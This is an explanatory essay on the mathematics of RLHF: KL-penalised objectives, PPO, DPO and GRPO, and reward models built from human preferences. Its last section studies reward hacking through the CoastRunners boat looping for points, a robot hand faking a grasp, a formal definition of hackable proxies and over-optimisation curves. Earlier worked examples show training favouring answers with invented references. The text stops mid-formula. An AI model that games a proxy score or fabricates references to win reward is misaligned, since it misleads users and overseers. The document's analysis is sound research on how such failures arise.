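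Suppose somebody asks for evidence that a herbal tea helps people sleep, and only three answers are possible. Answer A declines to comment, B is a short and accurate summary, and C is a detailed review citing several studies. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 20. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, and dividing by their total of 2.38 gives new probabilities of about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. With β = 0.5, the multiplier for answer C is 403, and its probability rises to about 0.89.

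Suppose the studies in answer C are invented. The reward model gave the answer credit for a confident list of references, but its true quality is 0. The last column of the table gives the average true quality in that case.

| | A | B | C | Average score | Average true quality if C is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| β = 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
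| β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.29 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 0.08 |

As the penalty weakens down the table, the score keeps rising. True quality rises at first, because training also moves probability from the useless answer A to the good answer B, and then falls well below where it started. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The penalty limits the damage, but it applies in the same way whether the score is mistaken or correct. If the studies had been real, β = 0.5 would have been the best setting in the table.

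The formula also shows which errors the penalty guards against. Answer C becomes more likely than answer A only if its score is higher by more than β times the logarithm of 0.70/0.05, or about 2.6β. An answer with a reference probability of one in a million would need a score about 13.5β higher than A's. The penalty is therefore good at keeping out gibberish that the reward model scores highly. It is much worse at keeping out plausible text that the reward model overrates, such as flattery or invented references, because the reference model already produces some text like this.

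It is less clear whether developers need the explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which models trained with the penalty scored higher on the reward model at the same distance from the starting model, but earned no more true reward. Stopping training at a chosen distance did about as well. If so, the benefit comes from limiting drift, and the penalty is one of several ways to do that.

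### Maximising reward or updating a belief?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. In the example with β = 1, the prior odds of answer C against answer A are 1 to 14 and the evidence favours C by 20 to 1, so the posterior odds are about 1.4 to 1. Training then amounts to variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a posterior that is too large to compute.

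Korbak and colleagues start their argument by removing the penalty. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring text. They stress that neither a perfect reward function nor perfect exploration would prevent this. They cite earlier work in which models trained only to maximise reward lost fluency and variety, on tasks including translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code.

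A standard Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. This suits a robot arm, which can lift a cup the same way every time. But a person who asks a language model for ten cat names wants ten different names. Korbak and colleagues observe that even when one answer is best, the full probability distribution carries information about how uncertain the model is.

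One can fold the penalty into the reward and still call the training reward maximisation. The new reward for an answer y is r(y) − β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]. This contains π, the policy being trained, so the reward for a given answer changes as the model learns, whereas a textbook reward function depends on states and actions and stays fixed. Korbak and colleagues regard the relabelling as correct but uninformative, since it gives no reason for choosing that particular reward.

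They support their view with what they call a double dissociation. Reinforcement learning without the penalty leads to degeneration, while other methods that move a model towards a target distribution without maximising any reward achieve comparable results. They conclude that moving the model towards a target distribution explains the success of RLHF, and that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for training language models.

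Later work on reasoning models has weakened the first half of this argument. As training runs grew longer, many developers, including those of Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1, removed the penalty, and the models still improved. Pure reward maximisation is less harmful when the reward is for a correct answer to a mathematical problem, because there are many ways to write a correct solution and an answer key is harder to exploit than a reward model. Models can still lose variety in their outputs, and Lambert summarises Skywork OR-1 as a recipe that avoids this "entropy collapse".

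The Bayesian reading also has limits, some of which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't explain other researchers' finding that reward in RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and it gives little guidance on choosing settings. In particular, developers pick β, which sets how strongly the evidence counts, by trial and error, but a Bayesian isn't supposed to choose how convincing the evidence is.

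The Bayesian reading is still compatible with control theory, and Korbak and colleagues place their account within a framework called control as inference. But it rules out the assumption, suited to the robot arm, that the reward defines the task completely and the starting policy is just a place to begin. Under the KL objective, the pretrained model also helps define what developers want.

### What PPO was built for

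Both descriptions leave open which training algorithm to use. The simplest policy gradient method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The model produces an answer, and the algorithm compares its reward with a baseline, usually an average of recent rewards. It then makes the answer more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the difference.

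REINFORCE had a poor reputation in robotics and games because its gradient estimates are noisy. A robot arm that moves randomly rarely succeeds, so a few lucky attempts can dominate an update. One large mistaken update can also ruin the policy, and because the policy collects its own data, the next batch may then contain nothing useful to learn from.

PPO, the algorithm used for RLHF from Ziegler and colleagues' work through InstructGPT, protects against both problems. To reduce noise, it trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state. A setting called λ determines how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions instead of actual outcomes. At λ = 1, it uses the actual outcome, and the critic supplies only the baseline. Lower values give steadier estimates but bring in the critic's errors.

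PPO prevents large updates by clipping them. Suppose a model gave a token a probability of 0.10 when it wrote an answer, and the clipping limit is 20%. If the answer turned out better than expected, training raises the token's probability but stops pushing it up once it passes 0.12. If the answer turned out worse, training lowers the probability and stops pushing it down once it falls below 0.08. This lets a developer safely take several steps on the same batch of data, which is valuable when each batch comes from a slow simulator. Clipping differs from the KL penalty, which limits the model's total distance from the original model rather than the size of each step from the most recent policy.

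PPO takes a lot of memory when training a language model, because it typically keeps four large networks loaded: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Zhu and colleagues also complain that PPO has many settings and that performance sometimes drops suddenly during training.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) doubted that a pretrained model needs this protection. Such a model could in theory choose from an enormous number of tokens, but at most points it gives nearly all the probability to a few of them, so the estimates should be much less noisy than for a policy that starts at random. Earlier studies had found that REINFORCE failed on language, but they had started from random or weak models.

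Their experiments tested PPO's components separately. On models based on Llama 7B, reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased, so relying more on the critic's predictions made results worse. Turning off clipping made no meaningful difference, and when it was on, it affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch. Treating the whole answer as one action did not reduce performance. Across all their pairings of datasets and models, a basic policy gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a method's answers.

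This is good evidence about RLHF as developers practised it in 2024, with fairly short answers and models of modest size. It doesn't show how the same components would perform on reasoning tens of thousands of tokens long.

### DPO and GRPO

A more radical simplification had appeared in May 2023. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for π* and solves it for the reward:

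r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The term with Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. In the example with β = 1, training raised the probability of answer C from 0.05 to 0.42 and lowered that of answer A from 0.70 to 0.29. The logarithm of the new probability divided by the old is about 2.1 for C and −0.9 for A. The difference is 3, which is the gap between the reward model's scores. Anyone who has the language models from before and after training can recover this gap without seeing the reward model.

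RLHF fits its reward model to people's comparisons using the difference in reward between the two answers. DPO instead writes this difference in terms of the language model's own probabilities and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the reference model and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the model currently ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

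Small teams had the resources to use DPO, and it spread quickly. Zephyr-β used it in October 2023, and Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B followed. Around the same time, Zhu and colleagues used a related formula in a method that still samples answers from the model, but trains it to match a target like π* by minimising a squared error. On models with up to seven billion parameters, this method beat PPO by a large margin when a separate reward model scored the answers.

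DPO's success showed that preference training did not require reinforcement learning, but DPO did not replace reinforcement learning. It usually learns from a fixed collection of answers, often written by other models, so it never evaluates the answers the model itself begins to write as it trains. Lambert says that methods based on reinforcement learning continue to win out over simpler alternatives. He explains this informally, saying that the updates "generally help the model a lot".

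The reinforcement learning alternatives that developers adopted kept the sampling but dropped the critic. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues recommend, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in its DeepSeekMath paper and used it for R1. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the whole group, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

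Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. RLOO gives the correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer −0.14. GRPO's weights are 2.65 and −0.38. If four attempts succeed, RLOO's weights are 0.57 and −0.57, and GRPO's are 1 and −1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives more weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Some researchers consider this a bias and leave the division out. GRPO's weights are then RLOO's multiplied by a constant. Others value the extra weight on a rare success on a hard problem. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every weight is zero under either method.

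With text, a developer can return to the same state at will. GRPO, for example, uses this to measure directly how well the policy does from a given state, instead of relying on a learned estimate. Lambert contrasts this with robotics, where taking many actions from one identical state is much less natural.

### What developers use in 2026, and what they needed to inherit

According to Lambert's account of current practice, updated at the end of November 2026, developers often run PPO and GRPO with a single update per batch. The policy being updated is then the same one that generated the answers, so clipping never takes effect and the methods are closer to REINFORCE than their names suggest. But DAPO, a recipe for training reasoning models, makes 16 updates per batch, and Tülu 3 used four for its smaller models and one for the largest, to keep training stable.

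PPO compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that generated it, to correct for the updates in between. The same kind of comparison now also corrects for differences between programs. Large developers generate answers with one program and train with another, often at the same time. Even with identical weights, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they use different numerical precision and hardware routines. These differences accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. To correct for them, many open-source training systems multiply each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped to keep extreme values from dominating. One system sets the cap at 2.

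Clipping token by token can also remove useful training signal. A token that matters to an argument but was improbable at first can quickly pass the limit, after which it stops receiving any signal. Two newer algorithms, CISPO and GSPO, address this. CISPO limits how much each token counts but never cuts its signal to zero. GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole answer, on the grounds that the correction should apply to the same unit as the reward. This treats the whole answer as one action, as in the bandit description, but here the purpose is numerical stability.

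PPO's critic and clipping are the clearest examples of techniques that language models inherited without much need. Both addressed real problems with policies that start at random, but pretraining had largely removed those problems before RLHF began. The assumption that language models needed these techniques was therefore misleading, though it mostly wasted memory, compute and engineers' time. The conclusion about the critic is provisional, because a method called VAPO has since obtained promising results on reasoning by training a critic more carefully. Critics, and perhaps discounting, may be more useful for long tasks with many real steps.

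The most direct evidence for using policy gradients to train language models comes from comparisons with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples. In an experiment Lambert describes, Chu and colleagues trained models to follow directions through city streets with instructions such as "north" and "east", then tested them with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the unfamiliar version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%.

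A study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which Lambert also describes, found that how much a model forgets of its earlier abilities depends closely on how far it has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Models trained on their own outputs moved less than models trained on outside examples. Whether training also made bad answers less likely had no discernible effect. GRPO may well be equivalent to training a model to imitate its own best answers, as *RL in Name Only?* concludes, but these results suggest that much of the benefit comes from using the model's own answers.

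The same finding helps to explain how reasoning models could do without the KL penalty, since learning from its own outputs already keeps a model fairly close to where it started. In RLHF, where the reward model is easier to exploit, most developers still use the penalty in 2026. It is arguably the most productive idea borrowed from control. The method works, and the formula for π* also lets developers predict what happens when the reward is wrong. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the formula approaches a model that always gives the top-scoring answer, even if the score is wrong and the answer's references are invented. Developers who drop the penalty rely on good checks and on stopping training in time.

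## Can human preferences be treated as a reward function?

The formulas for RLHF take the reward r(x, y) as given. An engineer can write a reward function for a robot arm, but developers of a language model have to estimate one from people's choices between answers. The estimate depends on assumptions about people that control engineers had no reason to make.

### From costs to preferences

The idea that one number can express what somebody wants is far older than reinforcement learning. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* traces it from a French logic textbook of 1662, through Jeremy Bentham's scheme for weighing pleasures, to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1931 gave both preferences and beliefs a numerical form. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy four conditions, there is a utility function for which the person always prefers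 the option with the higher expected utility. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that the field relies on this theorem to justify fitting a single number to human preferences.

Control engineers measured their costs, such as a robot arm's distance from its target. Replacing costs with rewards often removed the smooth guidance that a measured distance provides, and replacing rewards with human preferences brought further losses. A cost or reward function returns the same number whenever the same state and action recur, but a person may not. Lambert notes in Interconnects that people tend to like what they have seen often and that their happiness drifts back to a baseline after a change, so a rater's later comparisons in a day are not independent of the earlier ones. Preferences also lack a zero point. A distance of zero means that the arm has reached its target, but a comparison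 shows only that one answer is better than another, even if both are bad.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of 1 means about 73% of comparisons should favour the higher-scoring answer. In the herbal tea example, the scores of 0, 1 and 3 imply that people would choose the detailed review over the short summary 88% of the time.

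| Reward gap | Predicted agreement | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.41 | 60% | 59% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| Very large | 100% | 95% |

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and the update raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. When the chosen answer's score is higher by 3, the loss is 0.05 and the update is about a tenth as strong.

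The last column of the table shows a correction that Christiano and colleagues made in 2017. In the plain formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward between two answers grows. Real raters sometimes misread things or click the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that people respond at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted chance of choosing the better answer at 95%.

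Adding 5 to every score from a reward model doesn't change its predictions of which answers people prefer, so a score means nothing by itself. Developers compare answers to the same prompt, so the number added can differ between prompts without changing these predictions. This does no harm in RLOO or GRPO, which subtract the average score for each prompt.

A less obvious weakness is that the formula infers the strength of a preference from how inconsistently people choose. Suppose every rater prefers a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with a spelling mistake, and a safe drug dose to a lethal one. The best-fitting reward gap is then infinite for both, and the comparisons don't show that the second preference matters more. Some interfaces ask how much better an answer is, such as the eight-point scale Anthropic's early raters used, but Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces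 the data to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

Ranking answers by a single score also makes the ranking transitive. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, whether the answers differ in accuracy, tone, length or all three. Lambert lists some of the factors the score has to combine, including honesty, format, the rater's culture and the design of the interface.

### Many raters, one score

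The formula describes one person with slightly noisy tastes, but the comparisons come from many people. Lambert and colleagues cite studies in which raters and reward models agreed on roughly 60% to 75% of comparisons. If 60% of raters prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, the fitted reward gap between the two styles is 0.41. The gap would be the same if every rater slightly preferred brief answers and chose them 60% of the time.

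The difference matters once a developer trains on the score. With a KL penalty of weight β, a score gap of 0.41 makes the best policy multiply the reference model's odds of a brief answer by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. If the reference model writes both kinds equally often and β is 1, the trained model writes brief answers 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred them. If β is 0.1, it writes them 98% of the time, even though two in five raters preferred the other kind.

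Sometimes no score can represent a group's preferences. Suppose one rater ranks three answers, from best to worst, as brief, detailed, cautious. A second ranks them detailed, cautious, brief, and a third ranks them cautious, brief, detailed. Two of the three raters then prefer brief to detailed, two prefer detailed to cautious, and two prefer cautious to brief. The Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences best by scoring all three answers equally, although every rater has a definite favourite. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950 shows more generally that no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective ranking satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

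Economists have a well-known way around this problem. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group's preferences and each member's satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. But someone must choose the weights and be able to compare how strongly different people feel. In RLHF, the weights are usually accidental, because a rater who labels more comparisons counts for more.

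None of this surprised the people who built the systems, some of whom had explicitly set aside the problem of combining preferences, which is still unsettled. Lambert's lecture lists as an open question whether a developer should treat disagreement among raters as noise, as the Bradley-Terry loss does by default, or as information.

### Summed reward or regret

Christiano and colleagues scored each clip of behaviour by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people judge clips differently.

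One example compares two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, a car on course for a crash swerves and only scrapes the wall. Only the second clip contains a penalty, for touching the wall, so the first has the higher partial return, but most people would prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When nothing is left to chance, the regret of a clip is

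V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the return from a state under the best possible policy. Suppose each step on a grid costs 1 and a character stands five steps from its goal, so V* is −5. Two steps towards the goal cost 2 and leave three to go, for a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away from it also cost 2 but leave seven to go, for a regret of 4. The partial returns are equal, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 split between the clips. With regret in place of partial return, the same formula predicts that 98% of choices favour the first.

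The two accounts also differ over luck. Under partial return, buying a lottery ticket was a good decision if the ticket won, whereas under regret it was a mistake either way. Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did and produced policies that better matched people's interests. They acknowledge a weakness in the regret account, which is that it requires people to recognise good behaviour when they see it. This is less plausible the less a rater knows about the task.

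If people judge by regret, researchers who assume partial return are fitting the optimal advantage rather than a reward function, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The optimal advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available in the same state. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse action.

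Mistaking the advantage for a reward would be harmless if the estimate were perfect. The best possible return from any state would be 0, and a policy could earn it only by taking the best action every time. The advantage would be an especially helpful reward because it shows immediately whether a step was good. An agent could also act optimally without reinforcement learning by always picking the action with the highest advantage.

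An estimated reward function can be off by a constant, such as 0.1 too high at every step, and we cannot detect this error by comparing clips of equal length. The error matters a great deal when the agent can decide how long a task lasts. If walking in a circle earns slightly more than 0, an agent that maximises total reward will circle forever and never reach its goal. If every circle earns less than 0, the agent will end the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue.

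Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grids, using simulated raters who judged by regret. The paper's earlier version, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), reports 1,080 runs. Treating the advantage as a reward changed performance in 75 of them. In 73 of those, whether performance rose or fell depended, as they had predicted, on whether the best loop's total reward was above or below 0. In the other two, both approaches were close to optimal.

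They partly fixed the problem by including clips that continue past the end of a task, where every further step earns zero reward. These clips give the estimates a zero reference point, and performance improved greatly, though some bias remained. They also suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, so often made every episode the same length.

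Knox and colleagues then apply the idea to chatbots. In a conversation, the action is a whole reply, and the environment is the person who answers it. Developers train each reply on its own score and ignore the rest of the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns. The code is the same whether the score is interpreted as a reward or as an advantage. Ignoring later turns would be hard to justify if the score were a reward, because rewards are supposed to add up over a task, but picking the highest-scoring reply at each turn is correct if the score is an advantage.

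Suppose a user asks a vague question about a tax form. One reply guesses what they mean, and the other asks which country they live in. The second reply doesn't answer the question yet, but it leaves the conversation in a better position. A rater who prefers it has already taken the later turns into account, so the developer does not need to add them separately.

This is an attractive explanation of why such a crude procedure works, but it is an argument from consistency rather than an experimental result, since the human comparisons came from a grid world. Raters who see a single reply may not think about the next turn. Knox and colleagues also warn against concluding that partial return is safe. The free constant does no harm with a single reply, which is always one step long, but it could if developers used a model fitted this way to score every step of a long task. An agent's willingness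 to stop would then depend on whatever arbitrary value the constant took during fitting.

### Can every goal be written as a reward?

Even a perfect account of human judgement would not settle the more basic question of whether rewards can express everything people want. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward the agent receives.

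Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found simple exceptions for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. Suppose there are two states with the same two actions in each, and a designer wants the agent to choose a different action in each state. The agent may take the first action in the first state and the second action in the second, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal, each action must be optimal in each state. Choosing the same action in both states is then optimal too, and no Markov reward can rule it out. For the same reason, a Markov reward can't express the instruction to walk across a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

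A similar instruction for a language model would be to use either British or American spelling consistently. The difficulty disappears in this case because the state in text generation is everything written so far. A reward for the word "colour" can therefore depend on whether "organise" or "organize" came earlier.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show why in more general terms. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions:

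- Completeness: the preferences rank any two options, perhaps as equal.
- Transitivity: the ranking contains no cycles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: for any three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

These four conditions are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. The reward for a step is the utility of the history with that step minus its utility without it. A Markov reward also requires a fifth condition. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two continuations by a fixed factor, but it must never reverse which is better. A preference for consistent spelling violates this condition, because the spelling used earlier determines which continuation is better. The first four conditions are enough for text,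 where the state already contains the history.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify three kinds of task that Markov rewards mostly cannot express. One kind involves caution about risk. For example, a person may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. A function of the return that rises more slowly at high values can represent this caution, but Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a function across all possible sequences. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, in which no two routes lead to the same state, but set it aside because the designer would have to know the environment in detail. Text generation has this shape and the designer knows it, so a developer can transform the final score of an answer in any way.

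The second kind of preference concerns what is possible rather than what happens, such as an instruction to always be able to return to the start. In any one environment, some ordinary reward function can express this instruction, but no single reward function expresses it in every environment. This limitation hardly matters for a model that only writes text, but it matters a good deal for an agent working on somebody's computer, because whether deleting a folder is reversible depends on whether a backup exists.

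The remaining kind combines several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a trade-off between average scores only if the trade-off is a weighted sum. This limit does apply to text. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model that invents a reference in at most one answer per thousand. A penalty for each invented reference cannot reproduce that ceiling, because enough extra helpfulness would always outweigh the penalty for a few more inventions.

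Bowling and colleagues would reply that the ceiling is not a goal in their sense, because it violates independence. Suppose model X never invents references, while model Y is more helpful but invents one in two of every thousand answers. Y exceeds the ceiling, so X is preferred. Now suppose X and Y are each used for half of all requests in two separate mixtures, and the other half goes to a third model that is dull but never invents references. The mixture containing Y invents a reference in one of every thousand answers, which the ceiling allows. It is also the more helpful mixture, so the preference reverses.

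Skalse and Abate titled a 2022 version of their argument *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, but the two sides agree on the mathematics. They disagree about whether a preference that breaks the conditions still counts as a goal. Limits on rare harms are common in engineering and law, so excluding them by definition seems unsatisfying. Skalse and Abate also set a high standard by requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly, on the grounds that training rarely finds the best one. If a reward only had to make one fixed policy the best, some reward would always work.

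So the theorems are less of an obstacle for language models than for robots. The theorems' conditions are a greater problem. Lambert thinks essentially none of them hold in RLHF, where preferences drift, depend on how a question is framed and sometimes form cycles. Bowling and colleagues answer a similar objection by separating goals from behaviour, since a person may have a coherent goal and still choose inconsistently, but a reward model learns only from the choices.

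### Why a rough score has been enough

The best argument for using a scalar reward is that it worked. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a model over a hundred times larger. Even Knox and colleagues, who consider the assumptions unjustified, call the technique "remarkably effective".

There are good reasons to treat human preferences as a reward function. Judging is easier than writing, so raters can recognise good answers that neither they nor the language model could reliably produce. Random errors also cancel across raters. If each rater picks the better of two answers 65% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 101 raters is right about 99.9% of the time. A reward model gets some of the same benefit by pooling similar comparisons. With a KL penalty, the reward model only has to rank answers fairly close to those the language model already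 gives.

If most raters slightly overrate long or flattering answers, their errors do not cancel out, and more comparisons only make the reward model more confident in the mistake. Lambert's lecture cites studies of such biases, including *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), and notes that over-optimisation amplifies them.

Usefulness is also a weak test of whether a reward model represents human preferences. Lambert and colleagues observe that developers call a reward model good when it is good for the downstream task. But a score can improve a chatbot without representing what people want, let alone what a minority of them want. The defence based on usefulness establishes that a poorly founded score can produce a good assistant, but not that the same score is a safe target for much stronger optimisation.

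### Writing the aim down

Developers increasingly write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. Written aims were part of RLHF from the start. InstructGPT's raters worked from pages of instructions about what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless, so training the reward model was an attempt to recover those instructions from the raters' choices.

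Giving the document to a model directly removes some of the guesswork, but the training signal is usually still a number. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares two answers according to a written principle. These comparisons train a preference model whose score serves as the reward, so the method keeps the Bradley-Terry model and changes only the rater. OpenAI has trained reasoning models to recall and apply the text of its safety policies before they answer. Part of that training is still reinforcement learning, with a reward from a grader that can read the policies.

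Some written requirements can be checked without human judgement. Lambert describes a way to build comparisons from an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase". The developer prompts a model once with the instruction and once without it, a program checks both answers, and the one that complies becomes the preferred answer.

A rubric extends this to qualities that a program cannot check. It assigns points to criteria, and a grading model marks which ones an answer meets. For the question about herbal tea, a rubric might award 3 points for a direct answer, 2 for discussing side effects and 2 for explaining how studies measured sleep, and deduct 5 for an invented reference. The short, accurate summary gets 3 points. The detailed review with invented studies meets all three positive criteria but gets only 3 + 2 + 2 − 5 = 2, so the summary wins. If the rubric also awards 2 points for comparing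 the tea with other remedies, the review wins by 4 to 3.

The developer can prevent this by giving a score of zero to any answer with an invented reference. This veto is not a weighted sum, but it is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, because the theorem concerns averages over many answers and the veto applies to each answer separately. A reward function still could not express a limit of one invented reference per thousand answers.

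A rubric produces a scalar too, but people can read the rules behind it. Anyone can object to a 5-point deduction, whereas nobody can find the corresponding quantity in a reward model's weights. A written specification also changes the problem of treating many people as one notional person, because its writers decide whose view prevails and can say so openly, instead of leaving it to whoever labelled the most comparisons. Two graders may still read "harmless" differently, but their disagreement is about how to interpret a text.

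A written aim can guide a model without any scalar reward only when the model receives it as text, either in its instructions or in the documents it learns to predict. Developers combine these methods with training on rewards, which makes it hard to tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from the text. Lambert describes the link between training data and behaviour as largely unaudited. Outsiders can read the specification and test the finished model, but they cannot check the steps in between because companies rarely release their preference comparisons or their instructions to raters.

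## Did cheating by simulated robots and game players predict cheating by language models?

Training on an approximate score works only as long as higher scores come with better work. Researchers had seen scores rise without better work in games and simulations before anyone used reward to train a large language model.

### A boat and a hand

In the motorboat racing video game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for getting around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the company included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the trained agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after being hit, and it drove in a wide circle timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong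 way along the track, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

The targets worked as a shaping reward, an extra reward for progress towards a goal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article that draws on a list of about 60 such cases, points out that shaping can change which policy is best unless it has a particular form. In that form, the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any measure of progress and γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, a boat that circles back to the same Φ would gain no extra reward overall, whereas the targets gave a reward on every circuit.

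In the other well-known case, the reward came from people. In the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, people judged video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned to hold its manipulator in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers solved the problem for that task by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

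Krakovna and colleagues blamed such behaviour on the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which did what it was built to do. They expected correct specification to matter more as algorithms improved, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss. They also warned that the designer of a traffic-routing system might wrongly assume that the surrounding software had no security holes for a clever agent to discover, a concern that seemed far-fetched in 2020.

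### When is a proxy hackable?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, the 2022 paper with the household robot, contains the first formal definition of the problem. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected return. In words, some change of policy raises the score and makes the result worse.

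Suppose cleaning each of the robot's three rooms has a true value of 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this proxy is safe, because no set of rooms with a higher proxy score has a lower true value. The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, so its proxy score and true value are both 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, for a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy score but cuts the true value almost in half.

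The paper proves that nearly every proxy reward is hackable. If policies may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. A language model acts at random in this sense, so almost any reward that a developer can write for it is hackable. But a reward counts as hackable if even one harmful change in policy is possible. The proof doesn't show whether training will find that change or how much damage it would do.

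### The curves of Gao and colleagues

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage from optimising a language model too hard against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold model's score.

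They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO. The other, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

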